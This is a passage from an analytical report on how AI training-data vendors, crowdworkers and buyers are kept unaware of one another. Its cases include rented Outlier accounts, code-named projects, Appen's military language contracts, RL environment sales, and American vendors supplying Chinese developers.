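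In *GFI Report Exposes Systematic Labor Violations in Global Data Supply Chains* (2026), which announces a study of East Africa, the Global Fairness Initiative accuses technology companies of relying on subcontracting to get cheap labour while avoiding responsibility for abuses. It says firms deliberately use informal arrangements and often misclassify workers as independent contractors to keep them outside labour law. The announcement names no companies. If the charge is right, the purpose is to escape an employer's duties. Subcontracting may also hide the client's name, but it would save just as much money if every worker knew it.

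### Accounts for rent

Workers can also hide their identity from vendors, because crowdwork platforms identify workers mainly by their accounts, and accounts can change hands. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an undercover investigation by Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers, found Facebook and WhatsApp groups that trade in accounts for Outlier, CrowdGen, Prolific and other platforms. Some people buy an account outright, while others use one that belongs to someone in Europe or North America and split the pay with the owner.

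The trade exists because Outlier pays different rates in different countries and does not offer work everywhere. Many of the people in these groups are in Kenya, where Remotasks shut down in March 2024. Dzieza reported that in early 2023, Remotasks annotators in the United States generally earned $10 to $25 an hour, while those he spoke to in Kenya earned $1 to $3. A Kenyan who got half of the lowest American rate would make $5 an hour, more than the highest of those Kenyan rates.

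Bird and Schepers posed as a Spanish resident called Bartolome and joined a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members. A man with a Kenyan phone number offered to open an Outlier account in Bartolome's name, but the reporters stopped when Outlier asked for photo identification. They also tried to buy an account. They paid $70 and then another $30, but the seller
asked for $50 more and they never received the account.

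Next they posed as a Romanian called Tudor, who was looking for people to work on his accounts for 40 per cent of the earnings. Six Kenyans discussed the offer. One said he already worked on a Canadian's account and kept half the money. Another sent images of his work on an Italian account. A third, who claimed to manage a team, complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts and he couldn't work out why.

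This is good evidence that people offer and look for such accounts, but weak evidence of how much AI training is done through them. The reporters never got into a working account, and some of the sellers are swindling would-be workers. The Kenyans backed up their claims about their own work with images, which makes those claims more persuasive, but they were also trying to get hired.

When an account does change hands, the vendor doesn't know who is doing the work, because it checked someone else's identity. The client, a step further away, knows even less. AlgorithmWatch calls the transfer "chain lengthening" because it adds a link that appears in no contract. The person doing the work knows the platform and sees the tasks but, like other Outlier workers, doesn't normally learn the client's name.

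Account traders have to work in secret, since Outlier closes the traded accounts it finds. But they are hiding the worker from the vendor, and they have no use for the client's identity. Renting can even make a client's order less secret, because an extra person sees the tasks, one who has no agreement with the vendor and whom the vendor could not find if the material leaked.

The reporters asked Outlier whether it could be sure who was doing its work and whether rented accounts might give malicious people access to sensitive material. Outlier did not answer directly. It said that every contributor must pass an identity check, and that it monitors behaviour in real time for signs of fraud and investigates suspicious accounts.

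This monitoring may be extensive. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints about Outlier in four EU countries. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, describes up to 19 trackers that monitor people as they work, recording keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research collective in Paris, found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of the whole session. Workers also have to send identity documents and a video of their face to an outside company. noyb says Outlier repeats these checks without explaining why. One obvious reason would be to catch rented accounts. Scale says it discloses its practices and that contributors consent to them, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026).

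If these allegations are accurate, Scale holds a detailed record of what workers on Outlier saw and did. An investigator with access to that record could reconstruct the tasks a client ordered, even if the workers had never heard of the client and had borrowed their accounts.

Clients that can't accept unknown workers have to pay more for a shorter chain of subcontractors. The US government is unlikely to show classified data to labellers abroad, so Scale opened an office in St Louis in 2022 and announced plans to hire 200 people, many as labellers. Cai describes this domestic workforce as much more expensive than Remotasks.

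## Code names, secrecy agreements and tasks split into pieces

A worker who knows which vendor she works for may still not know the client's name or what the task is for, and she can know one without the other. Vendors withhold this information by ordinary means, such as invented project names, confidentiality agreements and tasks too small to reveal their purpose.

### Bulba Ice and other invented names

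In December 2023 Dawn Alderson, who owns a hair salon near Philadelphia, saw an advertisement for work training AI and signed up with Remotasks. Some weeks later Remotasks invited her to join a project called Bulba Ice, which paid up to $700 for a spreadsheet of data from a small business. Alderson sent in sales totals, types of appointment and examples of her stock. She and the other business owners knew that the data had something to do with AI for business, but not who Remotasks' client was (*A Scale AI Subsidiary Targeted Small Businesses for Data*, Inc., 2024).

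Remotasks had told contributors it would pay only for datasets that client accepted. Alderson received $2,100 for three datasets, sent 37 more, and got nothing for them. In March 2024 Remotasks halted the project without warning. The project's Slack channel had more than a thousand people and one manager to answer them, and Remotasks told that manager not to reply. Josh Bicknell, who owns a tutoring company, says Remotasks deactivated at least 50 accounts after people complained. Scale said it had received more submissions than it expected and had paid for all the eligible ones.

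The quarrel was mostly about money, but some contributors also suspected the client would turn their data into a product and sell it back to them, or help their competitors. They couldn't judge that risk without knowing who the client was.

A code name protects a client best if the vendor uses it only once. Scale used "Bulba" at least twice, which offers a clue to who ordered Bulba Ice. Futurism, citing internal documents that Inc. obtained, describes a Scale programme called Bulba Experts, which trained Google's AI systems between March 2023 and April 2024. Bulba Ice ran within those dates, so Google may have ordered it too, but the shared word is weak evidence because Scale could have used "Bulba" for several clients.

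Dzieza gave "Pillbox bratwurst" as a typical project name in Marketplace's *Teaching AI to think like a human* (2023). On the platform of the vendor TELUS, a project called Spoofy Doo paid Egyptians $50 to record videos that imitated security-camera footage. The name may hint at the purpose, since engineers call fooling a recognition system "spoofing". Tech Policy Press could not establish who wanted the videos. Google is one of TELUS's biggest clients, but that only makes it a candidate. Another project asked people in six countries to photograph and film their own identity documents, for $25 in the United States and $7 in India, and gave no information about where the images would go.

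A code name doesn't always hide the client from the workers, though. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, describes hundreds of contractors who read real conversations with ChatGPT, summarise what the user wanted and rate several possible replies. The conversations and instructions make it obvious to them which product they are improving, so the name "Lily" can hide the work only from outsiders. ChatGPT's users probably don't know about the work, and some of them ask the chatbot to keep what they have typed to itself.

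### Workers who may not compare notes

Platforms often require workers to sign a non-disclosure agreement when they accept a task, according to Tech Policy Press. Appen, an Australian vendor, tells workers in its terms of use not to discuss confidential information in any group or chat outside its own channels. Dzieza told Marketplace that some workers are not allowed to discuss a project even with their colleagues.

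Secrecy agreements stop workers from pooling what they have seen, which matters a great deal if each worker has seen only a fragment. Fifty people who have each labelled one aerial photograph might work out which country the photographs show by comparing them, though each person alone would know very little.

Many workers talk about their jobs despite secrecy agreements. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*, a summary of Dzieza's investigation, mentions clandestine WhatsApp groups where workers trade advice about finding good jobs and avoiding bad ones. The agreements can still frighten people. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan who labels data from her home in Medellín, spoke to reporters under her own name despite threats of retaliation from Appen, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. AWU-CWA and TechEquity want American data workers to be able to organise without fear of breaching restrictive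 agreements. A worker with no interest in exposing a client might still hesitate to describe her job to a union.

A confidentiality agreement for Project Lily protects ChatGPT's users as well as OpenAI, since a leak can hurt both. Cox saw leaked instruction guides, Slack channels and real users' prompts from the project. Contractors don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. OpenAI filters personal details out of the conversations but acknowledges that the filter misses some.

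### Long instructions and small tasks

When Dzieza tried annotation himself, one job was to label clothing in pictures. The manual ran to more than 40 pages and covered shirts on mannequins, shirts in mirrors and folded shirts, because a model learns from the labels and they have to be consistent. Someone who had mastered the manual could still only guess who the client was or why they wanted the labels. Instructions this detailed can leave out the purpose of the work because workers don't need to know it to label correctly.

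Arends and Cleary, who investigated the Toloka brand Mindrift, define micro-tasking as breaking a large project into small tasks that together form a training dataset. The tasks can be so small that a worker can't recognise the finished product from them. Mark Graham of Fairwork told Inc. that a person labelling an image from a drone can't tell whether the label will train a toy aeroplane or a military drone.

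Vendors would split the work into pieces even if they had nothing to hide, because splitting lets thousands of strangers share a job and lets software check their work. The reporters on the Mindrift story concluded, in an account for GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that the opacity they met was "by design". That is hard to prove for task-splitting alone. Invented names are better evidence of intent, because a project would run just as smoothly under a descriptive name such as "Shirts for Client X" as under "Pillbox bratwurst".

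Small tasks sometimes still reveal their purpose. Kauffman (2026), in *Done Data Work?*, recalls her work on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where a customer called GeoHIVE paid her to find things in aerial and satellite photographs. For several years these were whales, nesting cranes, solar panels and the tortoises of the Galápagos. Then she was asked to mark border crossings, and the examples showed footpaths and single tyre tracks in a desert. A set of 10 to 15 images paid 25 to 65 cents. She did a few sets and stopped because she suspected that someone would use the labels to catch people.

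Kauffman had seen GeoHIVE's name for years, but she looked it up only after the subject of her tasks changed. She learned more from that change in a few minutes than she had from the name. GeoHIVE belonged to Maxar Intelligence, which had contracts with the US Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Defense. Kauffman never learned what became of her labels, and she allows that the project may have been a good one.

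### Appen and the US military

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, found most of these practices at one company, Appen. Its investigation came out in February 2026, and the Pulitzer Center, which funds reporting, carried it as *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026).

Appen, founded in Sydney in 1996, claims a workforce of a million people who speak more than 500 languages. Their work produced a large catalogue of speech and text, which Appen sells to makers of transcription and translation software. The reporters saw military contracts worth $17 million that US agencies awarded to Appen between 2005 and 2020 for language projects.

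Between 2015 and 2017, Appen worked on three subcontracts, worth $287,500 in total, to supply language data for a "tactical language interpreter". One of them mentions the Rivet Joint, a spy plane that can intercept communications from 150 miles away. A secretive Air Force unit called Big Safari equips these planes. The reporters value the Rivet Joint work at $145,000.

The interpreter's role is still unclear. The only other reference the reporters found, in a veterans' newsletter, described an AI system meant to "streamline voice data processing". The Air Force may have used Appen's data to process intercepted speech, test new equipment or train the crew. The reporters sent freedom of information requests to several military units. Most did not reply or said they had no relevant records, and one sent 720 fully blacked-out pages.

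Two of Appen's military contracts mention Somali. In one, Appen sold a database of Somali telephone conversations, with transcripts, for building speech recognition. The other was for an Air Force research project on "speech and audio exploitation technologies". The reporters saw no evidence linking either contract to the Rivet Joint. US forces have fought in Somalia since at least 2007, and the monitoring group Airwars estimates that they have killed between 93 and 170 civilians there.

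Former managers said international sanctions made it too difficult to recruit and pay people in Somalia, so Appen looked for Somali speakers in Kenya. One of them, whom the reporters call Ismail, had left Somalia as a child and was living in Kakuma, a refugee camp in the Kenyan desert. He transcribed and translated for Appen at various times between 2015 and 2018, and remembers that the pay was good.

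Ismail typed out exactly what he heard, including interruptions. The recordings followed no order. One might be two minutes of someone in a market, and the next might be a person worried about security in the city. He did not know who the client was, and Appen's platform hid even the project manager's name. He and his friends used to ask one another what the work was about, but they never reached a conclusion.

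The people above him knew more, but not everything. All nine former managers the reporters interviewed said Appen closely guarded the specifics of its military projects. One of them, Will, ran teams of Somali workers. He knew that some of his projects were for military agencies and understood their technical goals, but he did not always know why the client needed the data. He generally thought the work was peaceful, but one project made him feel he was "part of a war somewhere", and he could not get further answers about it.

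Even within a single company, without further subcontracting, people at lower levels knew less about the client. Appen held the contracts, Will knew what sort of client he was serving, and Ismail knew neither the client nor the purpose. The three subcontracts also imply another contractor between Appen and the Air Force.

The reporters say they do not know whether Ismail's recordings, or any other particular worker's task, served a military contract. Their evidence is that Appen sold Somali data to the US military and that it paid Somali speakers in Kenya to produce such data. People who retell the story often miss this, and Kauffman and Tech Policy Press both write as though the reporters had proved the link. The link is quite possible, and Appen, which did not answer the reporters' questions, could presumably confirm or rule it out from its own records.

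Even Appen might not have been able to tell Ismail at the time, though. If a vendor adds recordings to a catalogue to sell later as off-the-shelf data, there may be no end client yet when the worker transcribes them. The vendor could sell the same two minutes of market talk to a phone maker one year and an air force the next.

### Toloka and Project Maven

In two older cases, reporters connected workers' tasks to a client. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported in *Paid pennies to train tools of repression* (2024) that Toloka, then part of the Russian technology group Yandex, had hosted tasks for NTechLab and Tevian since at least 2019. Both companies supply software to Moscow's network of street cameras, which the authorities have used to find and detain protesters. The European Union sanctioned both companies in July 2023.

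Workers in India, Turkey, Pakistan and Bangladesh drew boxes around human bodies or photographed their own faces. In one task reported in the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *How your data ends up in AI training sets* (2024), they recorded whether a man in a street video "runs", "rides a bike" or does something else.

Jasper Jackson, who edited the investigation, later said the workers had "no idea what they were feeding their data into", according to GIJN's *Tips to Investigate AI Labor Abuses in the Global South*. They did not know the purpose of the work, but they could often see the client's name on the screen because of what the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *How we found our gig work surveillance scoop* (2024) calls a quirk of the platform. Even so, a worker in Bangladesh could read "NTechLab" and have no reason to connect the name with Moscow. Toloka said that the two companies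 had dealt only with its Russian subsidiary, and that its European and American companies had never served them.

In October 2017, Google sent aerial images to the crowdwork platform CrowdFlower, later renamed Figure Eight, for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone video with AI. Workers labelled the images so that Google's software could tell buildings from trees. The Intercept (2019) reported that these workers did not know they were working for Google or for the military. Will Pleskow, a Figure Eight account executive, confirmed this and said that customers could choose to show their names but mostly stayed anonymous. One worker recalled that tasks usually came with a reason, such as helping machines to recognise a product.

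The public had trouble seeing the deal from the other side as well. Google's contract with the military ran through a staffing company, ECS Federal, as The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting* (2018) revealed. The whole chain looked like this:

Pentagon → ECS Federal → Google → CrowdFlower → worker

Google's employees protested when they learned of the project. Several resigned, and Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Pleskow said he had heard of no unease among the crowdworkers, but any who never learned that they had taken part could not have objected to it.

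### Why clients want secrecy

Developers have good reasons to keep their orders confidential. A labelling job can reveal trade secrets, and it may require thousands of people, many of them poorly paid. Dzieza told Marketplace that leaks are hard to control under those conditions. Companies therefore prefer workers to know little. Some government work is also classified, and even Kauffman, who regrets working on such projects, accepts that the information needs protection.

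Google's break with Scale AI, after Meta bought a 49 per cent stake in Scale in June 2025, suggests how much a developer values this secrecy. Google was Scale's largest client. It paid Scale $150 million in 2024, about 17 per cent of Scale's revenue, and had set aside $200 million for 2025, according to Verdict, citing Reuters. After the purchase, Google began talks with Scale's competitors about taking over the work. OpenAI also began to phase out its work with Scale within days, Metz (2025) reported in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*, although a spokesperson said that Scale met only a small fraction of OpenAI's data needs. A month later, Scale cut 200 employees and 500 subcontracted workers, according to Silva. Scale says it is still independent.

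Google probably wouldn't have planned to move $200 million of work to new suppliers over a minor worry. Its reported worry was that Meta, a part-owner of the vendor, might see every order the vendor received, along with the budget and schedule. A code name on a labeller's screen wouldn't prevent that. The episode is strong evidence that developers want to hide their orders from rivals, but only indirect evidence that they need to hide them from workers. The best argument for secrecy towards workers is still that they might leak information, as someone did with Project Lily.

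### Why workers want to know

Joan Kinyua, president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, told the reporters on the Appen story that people sometimes find out afterwards that a project endangered others or offended their own morals, and then blame themselves. Santosh, an Indian worker who had done tasks for NTechLab through Toloka, was alarmed to learn what the work might have contributed to. The sociologist Juliet Schor told The Intercept that workers should have a right to know what they are working on, particularly if it is morally or politically controversial.

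Milagros Miceli, who leads a research group on algorithms and ethics in Berlin, told Tech Policy Press that outsourcing cuts workers off from the final client, and that they should know who that is and how much profit their work brings in. Workers need the client's name to argue about pay, but those who don't want to help build a weapon need to know what the work is for, and the client's name may not help them find out, as the Toloka case shows.

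In a non-random survey of American data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 54 per cent of respondents were concerned about AI's role in surveillance, and 52 per cent believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs.

As a modest remedy, Kauffman proposes that platforms ask workers whether they refuse projects for weapons or surveillance. Platforms already ask workers what music they like and which devices they own, and use the answers to decide who sees which task. The client could stay anonymous, so the proposal is compatible with most of the commercial reasons for secrecy. But somebody would have to classify each project honestly, and clients have less reason to do so the more they have to hide. A vendor that makes off-the-shelf data may not know whether the data will be used for weapons or surveillance.

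### Agent tasks are harder to disguise

Kauffman recognised a border from a few tyre tracks, and a worker on an agent task has far more to go on, because the task contains a goal, the software for reaching it and a test of success. *Why Data Labeling Startups Are Paying HVAC Companies $150,000 For Data* describes Hogle, a former investment banker who works at a heating and air-conditioning firm with 14 employees. For the vendor micro1, he comes up with tedious jobs he would like to automate, such as processing invoices or doing the payroll, and ranks how quickly and accurately different AI models do them. The models are anonymous, so he doesn't know whose they are, but he can almost certainly tell from the tasks that somebody wants AI to do office work.

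The familiar practices would therefore affect an agent-training order unevenly. Apart from Hogle's case, the entries here are inferences from how such tasks work.

| Practice | What it hides from the person doing an agent task | What it hides from outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Code name | The client, unless the software gives it away | Client and purpose, if they see only the name |
| Anonymous managers and models | The client | The client, even if the task leaks |
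| Instructions without context | Little, since they must state the goal and what counts as success | Little, if the instructions leak |
| Splitting the work | The purpose, for people who make only parts | The purpose, if only the parts leak |
| Confidentiality agreement | Nothing | Client and purpose, while workers comply |

Splitting a task into pieces is the practice most likely to hide its purpose from workers. Suppose Alder, the invented developer that wanted 2,000 spreadsheet tasks, had asked one group of people for fictional invoices, another for a copy of an accounting program and a third for rules that check arithmetic. None of these jobs would necessarily look like agent training. The spreadsheets that Alderson sent to Bulba Ice are just as ambiguous, since they could be used as files in a simulated office or to help a chatbot answer questions about running a salon.

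Somebody still has to assemble the pieces and test the whole task, because a single piece, such as a folder of invoices, doesn't show whether the task is too hard or its grader too easy to cheat. The tester has to open the program, pursue the goal and check the score. The testers could be a handful of people, and if Alder assembled the tasks itself, they would all be its own staff. Even a tester who sees the whole task may not know whether the client will use it to train a model or only to measure one.

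A confidentiality agreement works no matter how much the task reveals to the worker. A tester who has spent a month inside a copy of an accounting program, watching a model learn to pay suppliers, may know exactly what she is helping to build. If she keeps to her agreement, an outsider learns no more from her than from someone who drew boxes around shirts in photos.

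## What sellers of agent-training tasks know about their buyers

A company that sells agent tasks usually knows more about the buyer than the people who make the tasks do, because it has to agree on a specification with the customer, deliver the tasks and collect payment. Barber and Denain found in their interviews for Epoch AI's newsletter that environment companies can't always see how customers use what they buy, but a company can lack that information and still know who the customer is.

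Suppose Alder, the invented developer, orders its 2,000 spreadsheet tasks directly from a vendor. The vendor knows the buyer but may not know whether Alder will train a model on the tasks or only test one. Barber and Denain's interviewees were in the same position. Another vendor might see from a specification that somebody is training an office agent, but know only the name and bank details of the company that placed the order.

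### One environment, three uses

Developers buy environments mainly for reinforcement learning, but also for benchmarking and supervised fine-tuning. In benchmarking, the developer uses the same tasks and grader to measure a model without training it. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer selects successful attempts and trains a model to imitate them. The same files can serve all three purposes, so a seller can't tell from its own product how the buyer is using it. The seller often delivers the environment as a Docker container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. Once the container is running on the customer's computers, the seller no longer sees what happens in it.

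Barber and Denain asked one founder how customers used the company's environments. The founder couldn't say how much they used them for RL and how much for producing "gold trajectories", which are human-checked examples of a task done well. Developers use gold trajectories for supervised fine-tuning, so both uses are training, and an outsider who only wants to know whether a developer is training agents can ignore the distinction. Doubt about whether a customer is training or testing would matter more, although orders for testing are apparently much rarer.

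The specification often gives the vendor a hint about how the customer will use the tasks. RL needs tasks that the model solves at least occasionally, whereas a benchmark can include tasks that every current model fails. A customer who insists on a minimum success rate for its own model is therefore probably planning RL. Supervised fine-tuning needs only one good solution to each task. One founder said that developers who trail the leaders tend to prefer it because large-scale RL is hard to run. A vendor could still guess wrong, and a customer can change its plans after delivery.

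### What each kind of order gives away

A vendor that receives an order for a whole environment learns which software the buyer wants its agent to master. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, put the usual price of a copied website at about $20,000 and report that OpenAI bought hundreds of these copies to train and develop ChatGPT Agent. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as the office chat program Slack. A vendor that builds a working copy of Slack for an AI developer can be fairly sure that the customer is interested in agents. It learns less about how capable the customer's model is, because the customer can write its own tasks for the finished copy.

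Other developers already own environments and buy only what goes into them. seanzcai's *An AI Bubble is a human data problem* describes buyers that ask vendors for tool calls, scoring rubrics, checking functions and written-out reasoning, all to the buyer's specification. A task usually costs $200 to $2,000, so Alder's 2,000 tasks would cost between $400,000 and $4 million. The environment company Mechanize estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on compute for each task during RL, which would come to $4.8 million for Alder's set. Bad tasks waste that money, so the buyer has a strong reason to tell the vendor exactly what it needs.

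These orders also come in series. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) describes developers that run experiments, find what the model still can't do, and go back to the vendor for data to fill the gap. A vendor that fills such orders for a year builds up a record of where its customer's models are weak. Google reportedly left Scale AI to keep Meta from getting this kind of knowledge.

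Technical requirements can also point to the buyer. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic requires its vendors to build for particular sandbox frameworks. A sandbox is closed-off software in which a model can act without touching real systems. A vendor that knows the industry might recognise Anthropic from the framework alone, even if the order didn't name the buyer.

Recorded work can come from companies that never set out to sell data. Huxiu describes a founder whose AI application had collected a lot of data on how people used it. The founder asked a friend at the Chinese developer DeepSeek where models were heading, and the friend suggested selling the data. The application's users took no part in this conversation. The application already made a profit, but the prices were still tempting. The founder would have known any buyer personally, and a record of every step in a job is obvious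 training data for an agent.

Vendors learn the least about buyers of off-the-shelf packages, because they design the packages before they have a buyer and receive no specification. Two founders separately told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones, so a vendor needs four or five non-exclusive buyers to earn as much as it would from one exclusive buyer. The vendor knows whom it invoices but learns little more than which package the customer chose. When the packages are free, it may not learn even that. The company Prime Intellect, for example, publishes its environments openly and runs a hub for sharing them, so users can download one without paying an invoice or talking to a salesperson.

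The prices in the table below come from Barber and Denain, Kourabi and Patel, and Huxiu. The other entries are mostly inferences from how the goods work, assuming the buyer orders in its own name.

| What the developer gets | Reported price | What the seller learns about the buyer | What the seller learns about the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole environment | $20,000 for a website; about $300,000 for a good copy of Slack | Its name, and which software it cares about | An agent will work in this software; training or testing is unclear |
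| Tasks and graders for the buyer's own environment | $200 to $2,000 a task | Its name, its technical format and often its model's weak points | Probably RL, if the buyer sets a minimum success rate |
| Recorded work sessions | About 10,000 yuan a session in China | Its name | Probably training by imitation |
| An off-the-shelf package | A fifth to a quarter of the exclusive price | Its name | Very little |
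| A free download | Nothing | Often nothing | Nothing |

### A few large buyers

Most environment companies have so few customers that they can easily keep track of them. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 such companies in January 2026, nearly all with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. They think Anthropic works with more than a dozen of them, often as their first customer, and that OpenAI buys from fewer vendors but spends more on data overall. Palazzolo also reports in *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion* that Anthropic has tried many startups. At Google DeepMind, researchers in different teams drive the purchases, so Google might have trouble listing all its vendors.

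The big vendors also depend on a small group of buyers. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, of which about $559 million (91 per cent) came from companies that build foundation models, the large general models behind products such as ChatGPT. *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026), a profile of the company, cites these figures from fundraising documents that The Information obtained. Mercor paid about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. Forbes put Surge AI's revenue at about $1.2 billion in 2024, according to Huxiu, while Kourabi and Patel estimated in January 2026 that it was closer to $1 billion a year. Dagher cites an industry count in which four American companies hold more than 75 per cent of the market.

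All these figures mix environments with other kinds of data. The best-known figure for environments alone comes from The Information, which reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. *The data industry is still immature*, by tomwong001, mentions reports of Anthropic and OpenAI spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and of a single environment costing more than $1 million, far above the prices that Barber and Denain heard. These annual sums are modest for the buyers. Barber and Denain compare them with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026.

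A single contract is smaller still, typically six or seven figures a quarter. An order for $400,000 would be easy to overlook in OpenAI's accounts, but it might cover half the quarter's salaries at a vendor with 15 employees. Someone looking for agent-training orders would therefore do better to start with the sellers' financial records.

### American vendors and Chinese developers

Vendors' knowledge of their customers matters most when the customers are controversial, and the best-reported example is the sale of American data to Chinese AI developers. Forbes reported on the trade on 5 August 2026. *The $500M Side Door*, a newsletter article by Roko's Basilisk, says that sales teams from the big American vendors travelled to a machine-learning conference in Seoul expecting to meet their usual American customers, and found Chinese developers there who had specific purchases in mind.

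Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, prepared a request for training data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems. "Self-improving" presumably refers to models that do AI research and help build their successors, though it could mean something more modest. A government that limited the training of autonomous agents would probably want to know about an order like this before most others. Tencent was open about the subject with the vendors it hoped to buy from. Nobody has reported that a vendor filled the request.

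Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies, or some $83 million each on average. Forbes got the figure from two entrepreneurs in the data business, who said they had it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. EconoTimes points out that the figure covers data labelling in general and that Forbes gave no separate amount for RL environments. People often quote it without mentioning that it is a second-hand estimate or that it covers much more than agent training.

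Huxiu's Chinese account suggests a smaller market, with the country's whole budget for core high-end data between 1 and 2 billion yuan, or roughly $150 million to $290 million. Both estimates can be right only if a large part of the $500 million went on simpler data, or if the two cover different periods or companies. Neither comes with a calculation, so they support little more precision than "hundreds of millions of dollars".

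The figures for individual vendors are firmer but cover only a small part of the total. AfterQuery had at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers, according to Forbes. Mercor got about 2 per cent of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese developers. If that quarter accounted for half of the $614 million it made in the half-year, its Chinese revenue was about $6 million, or $25 million over a full year. Together, the two companies would account for $75 million of the $500 million. Surge may account for much of the rest, since its chief executive, Edwin Chen, had travelled to China to meet developers' executives, but Forbes had no sales figure for it. None of the three companies denied having Chinese customers. Mercor declined to comment, and AfterQuery and Surge said they do not disclose customers.

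Kourabi and Patel had already written in January that they thought Surge was selling to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai. They believed that access to Surge's RL environments had played a huge part in improving Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6, but they published no invoices or contracts. They also thought that most Chinese developers were only beginning to expand RL, with Alibaba's Qwen team using about 5 per cent as much computing on the later stages of training as on the first. A few good environments could still have made a difference, but Kourabi and Patel could not separate the environments' effect from everything else Moonshot and Z.ai did.

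In November, the newsletter ChinaTalk connected nine named vendors with work for Chinese developers: Mercor, Surge AI, Turing, AfterQuery, Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint and Invisible. The evidence varied by company and did not show that all nine sold environments. The firmest claim about agent training is that Mercor sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. ChinaTalk also warned that environments for cybersecurity or biology could be dangerous, but it did not establish that anyone had sold those to a Chinese buyer.

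Other vendors have sought Chinese business more openly. The Information's *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* is about Appen, an Australian vendor that also sold language data to the US military. Osawa reported in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* (late November 2026) that Mercor planned to open an office in Asia in 2027 to win more clients there, including Chinese developers.

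An experiment that Mercor published in September gives some idea of how much a modest set of tasks can improve a model. Specialists wrote 1,928 tasks for further training of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large model by Alibaba. On a separate test of 480 tasks, the model's single-attempt success rate rose from 16.11 to 27.29 per cent, or roughly 54 more tasks solved. At ordinary prices, the training tasks would cost between $0.4 million and $3.9 million. Anyone can download the model, so Mercor didn't need a contract with Alibaba to do this work, and the experiment is not evidence of a sale.

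### The reaction in Washington and the quarrel over Mercor

On 30 August the New York Post reported that four big American vendors were still quietly working with Chinese developers. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman and former chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, warned that they would have to stop if they wanted government contracts. The threat had some force because Surge had listed the US Army and Air Force among its customers, and Mercor had told its staff in July that it had won a federal contract. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, replied in *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety* (2026), published on People's Daily Online, noting that one of the vendors got only about 2 per cent of its revenue in one quarter from China.

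In November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese AI models. One of its five findings is that American firms are helping to supply the data that trains these models. But the investigation focused on why American companies adopt Chinese models. The only companies the committees name as sources of documents and briefings are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (which makes the coding tool Cursor), none of which is a data vendor. The finding shows that Congress has noticed the trade, but it is weaker evidence about the trade itself than ChinaTalk's data on particular sales.

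On 4 December, Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* summarised a Forbes story in which founders of two competitors, micro1 and Scale AI, attacked Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients. They alleged that China was getting data connected with OpenAI and Anthropic. Mercor's chief executive confirmed that the company had Chinese clients, said they brought in less than 1 per cent of its revenue, and denied helping anyone to copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

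The critics would gain if customers left Mercor, so their motives are mixed, although Scale itself turned down a ByteDance deal in 2024 on national security grounds. Mercor's "less than 1 per cent" is lower than the 2 per cent Forbes reported for the second quarter. Chinese sales may have fallen, the rest of the business may have grown, or the two figures may count different things. On either figure, these clients are a small part of Mercor's business.

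According to Roko's Basilisk, vendors learn how to produce expert instructions and grading rules on custom projects for developers such as OpenAI, then use the same methods to make standard packages for several buyers. A Chinese developer that bought such a package could benefit from what the vendor learned on work OpenAI paid for without receiving any of OpenAI's tasks, and Mercor's denial does not rule this out.

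### The vendors knew their customers

In the deals that reporters have described in any detail, the vendor knew who the customer was. Tencent's name was on its request, Mercor had hired a manager to look after Chinese clients, and Surge's chief executive went to China. Mercor must also have known which of its customers were Chinese developers to work out that they provided 1 or 2 per cent of its revenue. The people who made the tasks may have known much less. Reporters wrote little about them, and a contractor writing software tasks for Mercor would have had no particular reason to suspect that the customer was Alibaba.

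The public knew almost nothing about the trade before 2026 because vendors don't publish customer lists and developers don't name their suppliers. Keeping it hidden didn't require a false buyer. Dagher, who wants the US government to restrict the sales, writes that "virtually no laws" govern them. A Chinese developer that can legally order in its own name gains little by paying someone else to do it, and would lose the chance to explain to the vendor what its model needs.

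This evidence is biased toward open sales, however, because journalists find sales through documents, messages and insiders that connect a vendor with a customer. If a Chinese developer had ordered through an unfamiliar company in Singapore, the vendor might have no Chinese name in its records, its staff would have nothing to leak, and Mercor would leave the order out of its percentage. The reported deals therefore show that open purchasing was common, but not that hidden purchasing was rare. Still, it is unlikely that many buyers hid their identity, because there was no legal obstacle to buying openly.

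### What Chinese developers make for themselves

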